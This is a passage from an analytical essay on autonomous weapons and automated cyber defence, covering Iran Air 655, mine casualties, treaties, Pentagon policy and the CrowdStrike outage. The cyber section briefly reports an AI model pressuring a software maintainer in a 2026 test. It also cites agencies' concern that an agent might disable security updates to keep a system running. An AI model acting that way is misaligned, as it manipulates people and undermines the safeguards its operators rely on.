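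Better training would presumably help, but Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If Hawley is right, human supervision of object-directed weapons adds less safety than the ICRC's description might suggest. The two shootdowns also expose a weakness in the usual argument for giving machines freedom against missiles. That argument assumes the target is empty, but the system may misidentify a target that has people inside.

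### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, William Rogers, decided to fire, but the disaster often comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons because the ship carried Aegis, a highly automated combat system.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) says the ship picked up a military identification signal, most likely from a fighter on the ground, and an operator wrongly matched it to the airliner. The crew then believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14. Aegis also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked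 about track 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing.

A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, didn't have Aegis. Its captain noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and wasn't emitting military radar signals, and concluded that it was a civilian airliner. He didn't pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

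Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In an attached review, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and had never been able to identify aircraft types, which people had to do. The altitude mistake puzzled him most. The reassigned track number may partly explain that mistake.

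This case shows that human approval may give little protection when the human is under fire, short of time and badly informed. It also shows that automation can contribute to a wrongful attack without controlling the decision to fire, since software reassigned the track number. We can't use the case to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would make such a mistake, because no machine chose the target.

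Work blames the disaster on overloaded humans and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. This is plausible, because the ship's radar correctly showed the airliner climbing, and a program could have flagged this. That supports using software to advise a captain, but it doesn't show whether Aegis, which couldn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter, would have done any better firing by itself.

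The target was never empty, even in the captain's mind. Had he been right, the missiles would have killed the crew of a fighter.

### Anti-vehicle mines

Armies have used anti-vehicle mines since the First World War, which makes them the longest field test of the idea that a weapon may act alone if it is meant for things. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) and SIPRI counted the casualties for each year from 2015 to 2018 in annual reports called *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents*, each covering the year before its publication (Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues 2016, 2017; Asylbek Kyzy, Hofmann and colleagues 2018; GICHD–SIPRI 2019). The counts include incidents in which researchers only suspected an anti-vehicle mine.

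| Year | Incidents | People killed or injured | Casualties per incident | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 178 | 598 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 2016 | 181 | 423 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 2017 | 169 | 487 | 2.9 | 51% |
| 2018 | 199 | 569 | 2.9 | 53% |

Over the four years, the mines killed or injured 2,077 people, about 1,100 (53%) of them civilians. Mali had 254 casualties in 2018, and civilian casualties there more than tripled in a year, according to Army Recognition's *GICHD and SIPRI release global report of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018*.

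A mine made for tanks kills farmers and bus passengers because it detects weight, and a tractor or a bus is heavy enough to set it off. Soldiers and civilians often use the same roads. When the fighting moves on, the soldiers leave, but the mine stays active with nobody watching to switch it off. Most of the people who still need the road are civilians. A bus also carries many people, so a mine that explodes under one can hurt far more people than a mine that someone steps on.

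An anti-vehicle mine meets none of the conditions that make other autonomous weapons safer. It can't distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one, often nothing keeps civilians away, and nobody supervises it.

These figures don't show that a weapon aimed at things is as dangerous to civilians as one aimed at people. Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, and 90% of them were civilians, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). That share is much higher than for anti-vehicle mines. This supports the harm claim only weakly, because the larger total covers a different year and includes unexploded shells and bombs, which people may find long after the soldiers have gone. Among mines alone, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024) attributes 833 casualties in 2023 to anti-personnel mines and 291 to anti-vehicle mines. The anti-vehicle figure had almost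 tripled in a year as casualties rose in Ukraine. Without knowing how many mines of each kind were in the ground, we can't say which kind is more dangerous per mine.

In some states, anti-vehicle mines threaten civilians more than anti-personnel mines do, although international law restricts anti-vehicle mines much less, according to GICHD's *487 casualties of anti-vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017* (2018).

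A rule that allows machines to attack anything that isn't a person is flawed because it permits anti-vehicle mines, which kill hundreds of people. Defenders of newer weapons could fairly argue that mines are crude and that a good sensor could distinguish a bus from a tank, but the rule would still permit the mines.

### Intercepting drones

The case for autonomy is strongest when the target is certain to be empty. Russia has sent large numbers of long-range attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and in 2025 Ukraine began mass-producing cheap interceptor drones that fly into the attack drones or explode beside them. An attack drone has no crew, and destroying it may save people on the ground. Dozens can arrive together at night, so a defence that needs a skilled pilot for every interception may run out of pilots.

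Many interceptors are less autonomous than the name suggests. A pilot typically flies the interceptor close to the target, and on some models software then follows the target for the last stretch. Under the ICRC's definition, an interceptor isn't an autonomous weapon if its software only locks on to a target a person has already chosen, but it would be one if it searched the sky and picked out drones by itself.

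The risk that such an interceptor will shoot down a crewed aircraft, as Patriot did, depends partly on the size of its targets. A system that attacks only drones the size of a dinner tray has a simple safeguard, because no aircraft that small can hold a pilot. Long-range attack drones are bigger and fly at speeds closer to those of light aircraft, so a system that targets them is more likely to hit a crewed aircraft by mistake unless the authorities have closed the airspace.

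Debris is harder to avoid. A drone shot down over a city will fall on the city, sometimes with its explosives intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone would kill an average of two people if it reached its target, while its debris would kill an average of 0.1 people if it were shot down over a suburb and 0.01 over farmland. Either interception is much better than none, but the one over farmland kills a tenth as many people on average. If the drone is off course and heading for an empty field, shooting it down over the suburb is worse than letting it continue.

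An interceptor system may need data on where a drone is heading and who lives below, much as Iron Dome uses a rocket's predicted path to avoid firing at those that threaten no protected area. Interception also raises a question of fairness, because the debris may fall on people whom the drone would not have hit. Most of us would accept that risk for the sake of a neighbour, at least if officials had decided in advance where interceptors may fire. This seems a good reason to have people set the firing zones, even if machines select which drones to intercept.

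### From equipment to people

Amoroso and Tamburrini worried that commanders who had autonomous weapons for use against things would eventually use them against people. There is little clear public evidence that commanders have done this with a weapon that armies first fielded against equipment.

Some examples that might seem to show a shift from targeting objects to targeting people don't show one. According to Saxon, South Korea and Israel guard their borders with weapons that can detect people approaching and shoot them. These systems show that states are willing to build machines that target people, but they were designed to do so from the start. Phalanx has moved from ships to land bases, where it shoots at rockets and mortar shells. Its targets there are still objects, though more people live beneath them. Patriot's targets changed from aircraft to missiles, but it still killed aircrew.

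The ICRC sees armed forces using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations, and it mentions loitering munitions in particular. One of its sources is a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some of these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that any of them had chosen a human target by itself.

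The danger that an anti-materiel weapon will be converted to target people probably depends a good deal on its sensor. Harpy finds its targets by their radar transmissions, which soldiers don't emit, so an army would have to rebuild it before it could target people. A munition that recognises trucks through a camera might need only new software, much as Canning's vehicle needed only a turn of its dial.

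## How weapons law and policy use the distinction

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded in soft targets, such as a human body. The Russian government didn't want to use the new bullet or to face it, so it invited other states to St Petersburg to agree on a ban. Since then, governments have tried to ban certain weapons for use against people while keeping similar ones for use against things.

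### Treaty precedents

| Agreement | What it forbids | What it still allows against objects |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams | Heavier explosive shells |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Attacks on civilians, and air-dropped incendiaries on targets in civilian areas | Many other attacks, including armour-piercing shells with an added fire effect |
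| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if they happen to blind someone |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mines that a person's presence or touch sets off | Anti-vehicle mines |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Most weapons that scatter small explosives | Weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than 4 kilograms, able to shut itself down and designed to "detect and engage a single target object" |

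In a 2019 policy note, Article 36 cites limits on four kinds of weapon as precedents for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Governments adopted these limits for different reasons. The bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers protect soldiers from injuries worse than needed to stop them fighting. The mine ban mainly protects civilians who use the land after the soldiers leave. The 1980 rules on incendiary weapons also protect civilians, but according to the ICRC's study of customary law, armies also may not use these weapons against soldiers if a less harmful weapon would do.

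The mine ban is the closest precedent because it depends on what sets off the explosion. The treaty bans a charge that the enemy's own footstep detonates, but not one that a watching soldier detonates by hand when the enemy appears. Most governments have therefore outlawed one very simple autonomous weapon aimed at people, while leaving its anti-vehicle equivalent legal despite the casualties it causes.

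Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, autonomy counts in a weapon's favour. The treaty bans ordinary cluster bombs, which scatter explosives over a wide area and can leave unexploded ones that injure people years later. It exempts certain weapons whose submunitions each search for a vehicle and strike only that, such as some German and Swedish-French artillery shells that carry two submunitions each. The American CBU-105 doesn't qualify because it carries too many, with 40 submunitions called skeets. The exemption applies even if there are people inside the "target object".

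These agreements work partly because inspectors can check physical facts, such as a bullet's weight or the number of submunitions in a shell. Definitions based on a weapon's purpose have caused more trouble. A 1996 agreement covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode near a person. Campaigners feared that governments would keep mines that worked against both people and vehicles by calling them anti-vehicle mines, and the 1997 treaty left out "primarily". But some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires or very sensitive fuses that a person can set off, and governments disagree about whether the 1997 treaty bans them.

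A clear rule can also lose support. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They understood the treaty's distinction between mines aimed at people and mines aimed at vehicles, but decided that they could no longer safely observe it.

### The Pentagon's directive

American policy uses the distinction to decide how much checking a weapon needs. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, allowed ordinary approval for supervised weapons that defended crewed vehicles, ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons could select their own targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A weapon that selected humans was still allowed if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before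 fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the directive's number and most of its structure. It replaced the phrase about humans with a requirement that the targets be "materiel", the military word for equipment. It also extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Its effect on some typical weapons would be roughly this:

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
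|---|---|
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| A similar gun that defends an uncrewed boat | No, though it did under the 2012 text |
| A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No |
| A missile that homes in on a person whom an operator has selected | No, because it is only semi-autonomous |
| A munition that searches an area for tanks | Yes |
| A sentry gun that selects people | Yes |
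| A mine or a cyber weapon | The directive doesn't apply |

A weapon that targets things therefore avoids the review only if it is also defensive and supervised, or if it uses non-lethal means such as jamming. A munition that seeks out tanks needs the same senior approval as a gun that seeks out people, unless an earlier approval already covers it. As the table shows, the need for review also depends on who selects the target. A missile doesn't need the review if an operator picks out a person and launches it at him.

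"Materiel" can have people inside. The directive leaves the definition to a separate Pentagon dictionary, which has long counted ships, tanks and aircraft as materiel. A supervised gun that fires at an attacking speedboat would seem to qualify for the exemption, even though the boat has a crew.

Developers of an exempt weapon must still test it under realistic conditions, obtain a legal review, and design it so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also expects them to document why the exemption applies. Commanders may not later use or modify the weapon for a purpose outside the exemption without senior approval, and a weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its intended targets change substantially. These restrictions are a sensible answer to the problem of Canning's dial, provided the organisation follows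 them.

It is hard to know how much the exemption matters in practice. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw the senior review as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems, which suggests that avoiding it was valuable. But Human Rights Watch, in its assessment of the 2023 directive, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

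As Human Rights Watch complains, the directive recognises the difference between people and things "primarily by loosening rules for the latter". When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Human Rights Watch also fears that the department will no longer try to prevent cases in which a weapon damages civilian infrastructure and people suffer as a result. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" as force that resulted in damage to people or objects that operators hadn't meant to target, while the new definition covers force used *against* such people or objects. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so this worry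 may be overstated.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable systems and respect for the chain of command. It doesn't distinguish between targeting people and targeting things. The deadline fell in early September. That week an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as unwritten. The update may change or remove the 2023 exemptions.

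Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to warn that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target so that an allied country would expel American forces. His concern about friendly fire is understandable given the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Patriot is the kind of defensive system that the exemption favours.

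Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses. Its firmest prohibition would bar the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, whether the target was a city or an empty missile silo. An earlier defence act already deals with notification when the Pentagon waives a review, according to AGORA's database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

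The near-miss record could be useful because public evidence about object-directed weapons consists largely of famous disasters and manufacturers' claims. Recording the times when a weapon almost fired at the wrong target would make it possible to estimate error rates before anyone died.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed writing the distinction into a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. The proposed ban repeats the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from the 1997 mine treaty.

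In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gives three reasons for the ban, all of them practical:

- It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police and border forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort.
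- Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify the weapons.

Some anti-materiel weapons could be misused too. A gang could do a lot of harm with a drone that targeted cars. But a weapon that recognises only warships or military radars would be of little use to a gang or a police force. The danger of misuse is therefore at least as strong a reason for the limit to military objectives by nature as for the ban on targeting people.

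That limit relies on a tank's legal status being more stable than a truck's. It would rule out autonomous attacks at any time on requisitioned vehicles, bridges, hotels and power stations. These include many of the targets whose destruction is most likely to harm civilians, so this half of the proposal might save more lives than the better-known ban.

The limit would also have a drawback. Soldiers often attach explosives to cheap civilian drones, and a hobby drone carrying a grenade is arguably military only because of how somebody is using it. A strict reading of "by nature" could forbid an autonomous system from shooting it down, even though nobody is inside it and it is about to kill someone. Negotiators could fix this by adding an exception for uncrewed objects that are attacking.

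Neither limit protects the crew of a tank, so the proposal makes better sense as an attempt to reduce unlawful killing than as an answer to the dignity argument.

### The Geneva drafts

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols include the rules on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that attack objects as well as people, despite the word "lethal" in the group's name. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it would not ban autonomous weapons from targeting people.

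The draft did contain a weaker version of the other limit. It lists several ways to maintain human control, one of which is that states "should" keep the weapons within a defined area and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC describes this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the draft doesn't include the words "by nature", so a truck that an army has taken over might well count as a military object while soldiers are using it. Read very literally, the phrase would also rule out attacks on people, since a soldier isn't an object, but states seem unlikely to introduce such an important prohibition through a recommendation near the end of a list.

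According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the draft no longer contained even this recommendation and still had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC objected to both omissions but called the text a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting treaty negotiations. It valued the parts that remained, including requirements for human judgement and realistic testing. This was probably reasonable, because rules about where, when and how long a weapon may operate can protect people from weapons aimed at things, whereas a ban on targeting people would not.

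The Review Conference in November didn't settle either question, but it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument that may or may not be binding. Jurist reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can keep treaty negotiations from starting. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots criticised it for delaying a ban on weapons that target people.

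### Disagreements about a rule based on targets

Most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people think such a ban is not enough by itself. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and to require that control for all other autonomous weapons. Under this plan, an anti-tank weapon that did not target infantry would still be legal only if its use were under meaningful human control.

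Article 36 worries that a ban on targeting people could become an excuse not to regulate other autonomous weapons. It points out that people may be inside or near the objects a weapon attacks, and that many of its objections to targeting people also apply to anti-materiel weapons. It accepts that using autonomous weapons against things may be justifiable in limited circumstances, though in 2019 it thought nobody had yet defined those circumstances.

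One of Article 36's objections to weapons that target people is that a commander who can't trust a weapon to recognise civilians may order everyone to leave an area before switching it on. The people who remain may then have to show that they aren't targets, although the law places the burden on the attacker. This argument seems just as strong for weapons that target vehicles. If an army clears a valley and releases munitions that attack any truck they find, a farmer who drives back to feed his animals has no way to show that he is a civilian.

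The German army used the distinction in almost the opposite way. In a position paper published in October 2019, its development office suggested that banning lethal autonomous weapons against people would be enough to prevent undesirable systems. The office defined these weapons very narrowly. According to the German text that Article 36 quotes, the weapon must be intended primarily to use deadly force against persons alone, and it must perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

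A weapon has to meet all of these conditions to fit the definition. A sentry gun that shot everyone it saw would not fit if its software never learned from experience. A drone designed to attack both soldiers and trucks would also be excluded. The word "primarily", which the drafters of the mine treaty had removed 22 years earlier, would create much the same loophole. A ban based on this definition would affect few weapons, if any, and the army could have supported it without giving up any weapon it was likely to want.

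The United States and Russia resist new binding rules. Jurist reports that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. These objections apply to any treaty, so they are little evidence of what either government thinks of distinguishing between people and things.

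A government could make a better case against that line. Existing law forbids weapons that can't distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. If a machine could pick out fighters more reliably than soldiers can, a ban would force commanders to use something worse, as in Wood's example of the bomb and the small armed drone. But this case depends on machines performing well in conditions where nobody has publicly shown that they do. A treaty could address this uncertainty by requiring states to review the ban every few years against published test results.

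The United States would have to change its policy to accept the ICRC's limits. The 2023 directive allows senior officials to approve a weapon that selects people as targets or one that searches for requisitioned trucks, and the proposed treaty would stop them from approving either.

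## Cyber defence

For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files without asking anyone, and few people have minded. The programs act on files and computers rather than people, and their mistakes are usually easy to correct. If acting only on things ever makes autonomy acceptable, it should do so in cyber defence.

### From an alert to a repair

Suppose a computer on a hospital's network becomes infected. A fully automated defence would go through six steps, at roughly these speeds:

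| Step | What the system acts on | Speed | Who loses out if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Records of what programs and users are doing | Seconds | Nobody at once, though a missed infection can spread |
| Classify | The label on an alert | Seconds | Nobody until the system acts on the label |
| Isolate | One computer or one user's account | Seconds | The nurse using it and her patient |
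| Block traffic | An internet address or a type of connection | Seconds | Everyone who shares it, perhaps including a laboratory sending test results |
| Patch | A program with a flaw | Minutes or hours to write, often days to test and install | Everyone who relies on the program |
| Restore | Disks and databases | Hours to weeks | Patients whose records changed after the last backup |

A mistake in the last step is easy to overlook. If the hospital restores its records from a copy made at 2 a.m., it loses the note about a penicillin allergy that a doctor entered at nine.

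Isolation can act on a thing or on a person. If a defence system takes a nurse's computer offline, she can use another one, but if it disables her account, she can't log in anywhere. Security teams treat these as two versions of the same response and can undo either in minutes. The distinction between people and things doesn't seem to guide them much here, even though disabling the account does more to stop her working.

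False alarms can outnumber real ones because infections are rare. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers and two become infected on a given day. A program that isolates every infected computer and one in a thousand healthy ones will isolate about 12 computers, ten of them healthy. The Patriot missile defence system had a similar problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

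Ten false alarms a day may still be worth accepting. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each alert, and each of the two real infections spreads to 30 more computers in that time, checking first leads to 60 extra infected machines. Isolating all 12 flagged computers immediately would interrupt ten people's work unnecessarily, for perhaps half an hour each. That is an easy choice for office computers, but a much harder one if one of the ten wrongly isolated machines displays the heart rhythms of patients in intensive care.

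### The argument from speed

AI agents have increased the speed and scale of intrusions into American government agencies and infrastructure companies, according to *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds that attackers still use the same tactics against the same weaknesses. It wants defenders to contain such intrusions faster, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers can now do in minutes the reconnaissance that used to take weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, so a defence that waits for somebody to read an email may well be too late.

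The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, required fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition. An earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge.

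For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11.

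These results are impressive, and AI models have improved since. But the totals overstate how well each system did, because a flaw counted as found if any of the seven found it. The contest also ran in an isolated environment, where a bad patch might lose a team points but couldn't break a hospital's pharmacy system.

After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software outside the contest. They had found 83 by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Maintainers of such software normally review a patch before accepting it, and in a 2026 test an AI model pressured one of them. In a British pilot that used AI to look for flaws in government code, officials learned that "finding isn't the same as fixing", according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*. People still had to prioritise the discoveries and review the repairs.

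The need for speed is a much stronger reason to let an AI isolate a computer on its own than to let it patch one. A few minutes can decide how far an infection spreads, and an isolated laptop is easy to reconnect. Patching is also urgent once attackers know about a flaw, but writing the patch an hour sooner helps little if testing takes a week, and skipping the tests puts everyone who uses the program at risk.

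### What officials recommend

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. Attackers can clearly tell when they have succeeded, and they usually lose little when they fail. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and they act on the live systems they are trying to protect. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon added that a defensive mistake which shuts down a company's computers may seem as bad to its directors as a successful attack. The main difference, he said, is that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

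The NCSC suggests judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop is low-risk on all five. Changing a firewall rule at every hospital in the country is high-risk on most of them, because it affects many people, interrupts essential services and may have unexpected effects. The list doesn't include whether the target is a person or a thing. A rule that allowed machines to act on things would permit both actions, so it would be little help in choosing between them.

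In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and both several agents and a human to approve actions with high stakes. They also want organisations to be able to return a system to an earlier, working state. They worry, among other things, that an agent will achieve its goal in a harmful way. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

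CISA helped to write this cautious advice and also wants faster containment. These positions are compatible because an organisation can program and thoroughly test a fixed rule that isolates any office computer showing certain signs of infection, without giving a language model control of the network. In its own advice on AI agents, issued in August, the NCSC says people should monitor high-risk activities as they happen and be able to stop an agent immediately, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*.

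The NCSC is planning a national defence called Cyber Shield, in which one set of agents would look for weaknesses and another would defend against them, "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. The NCSC admits that fully autonomous repair doesn't exist yet, and it has given no date for the project.

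Industrial control systems need more caution than office computers because disconnecting them isn't always safe. Disconnecting a laptop from its network harms at most its user, but a controller that adds chlorine to drinking water may stop, or add the wrong amount, if it loses contact with its sensors. The six agencies refer operators to separate principles on AI in operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), which call for human oversight and equipment that fails safely. In *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, Robb (2026) says security in this field is struggling to keep up with the spread of AI.

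### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack, caused one of the largest computer failures in history. That morning its maker, the American company CrowdStrike, sent out a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour, and Windows computers running Falcon installed it automatically.

The file required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it shouldn't have. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in an automatic checker had let the mistake through. The company had also sent the file to all its customers at once, instead of trying it on a few first.

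CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

An action that is easy to reverse on one machine can be very slow to reverse on millions. The fix for CrowdStrike's faulty update was to delete one file, but many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, so they couldn't download a correction. Technicians had to go to them, start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected systems were back by 29 July.

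Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, studied how the outage affected American hospitals. They already had a system for detecting ransomware attacks by checking over the internet whether hospitals' computers responded. It covered hospitals that used Epic, a widely used program for patient records. Every three hours it contacted the hospitals' internet addresses, counted the replies, and recorded an outage if the count differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, it also contacted the connections through which outside programs read patient records.

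Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had outages that day. The researchers identified 1,098 services that had stopped responding, and four of them worked out what each was for, partly by visiting its web address:

| Purpose of the service | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Viewing scans, monitoring a fetus |
| Running the hospital | 169 | Staff rotas |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
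| Irrelevant or unknown | 631 | Donation pages |

Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Connections to patient records failed 128 times on the day of the update, up from an average of six times a day in the two weeks before, so coincidence can't explain much of the rise.

The method can't show that any patient was harmed. A service that didn't respond to the researchers may still have worked inside the hospital, and they didn't ask staff. They also couldn't easily see services in the cloud or behind firewalls, so they probably missed some outages. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't checked which of the affected networks ran its software, and pointed out that a Microsoft cloud service had failed around the same time. This is a fair criticism of the exact figure, but it is less convincing against the general finding, since hospitals reported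 losing access to records and cancelling surgery.

CrowdStrike's staff wrote and released the file, so the failure didn't result from a machine's decision. It is still good evidence about automation that acts on things, because millions of computers changed their own software without anyone at the hospitals approving it. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because Falcon didn't misclassify healthy computers as infected. The danger came from so many computers failing in the same way at once. A nurse can use another computer if one in a thousand fails at random, but not if every computer on the ward fails together.

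### Deaths in hospitals without computers

The best evidence that losing access to computers can kill patients comes from attacks rather than defence. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied ransomware, which locks a computer system until its owner pays. It linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

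Attacked hospitals may differ from other hospitals, for instance by having older computers. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and measured changes from the week before the attack. The later victims show roughly what would have happened without the attack, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

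Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away, so the patients they admit afterwards may be healthier or sicker than usual. The death figure avoids this problem because it covers only patients admitted before anyone knew about the attack.

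If three in every 100 such patients would normally die, a rise of 34–38% means about four would. No one could distinguish one extra death from chance at a single hospital, so the finding depends on combining data from many attacks. The 34–38% range is not a margin of error, and the real uncertainty is probably wider. The study also provides little evidence about younger patients.

We can't apply this estimate directly to a failed defence. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike failure, reports that a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems for more than 24 days on average. Tully and colleagues measured a median outage of 5.1 hours in connections to patient records. But the effects of an attack and of the defence against it are hard to separate completely, because hospitals under attack often shut down their own systems to stop the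 infection from spreading. Ireland's health service did this nationwide in May 2021. Some of the deaths in the ransomware study may therefore have resulted from defensive decisions, though perhaps more people would have died without those decisions.

The same evidence supports both faster and more careful defence. Suppose an automated system prevented two attacks a year that would each have disabled a hospital's computers for 24 days, but its false alarms caused 20 outages of five hours each. The hospital would avoid 48 days without computers and lose about four. If harm grows steadily with time, the system prevents more harm than it causes. But if most of the harm comes in the first few hours, while staff are switching to paper, the 20 short outages could do more damage than the two long ones would have.

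### Other people's machines

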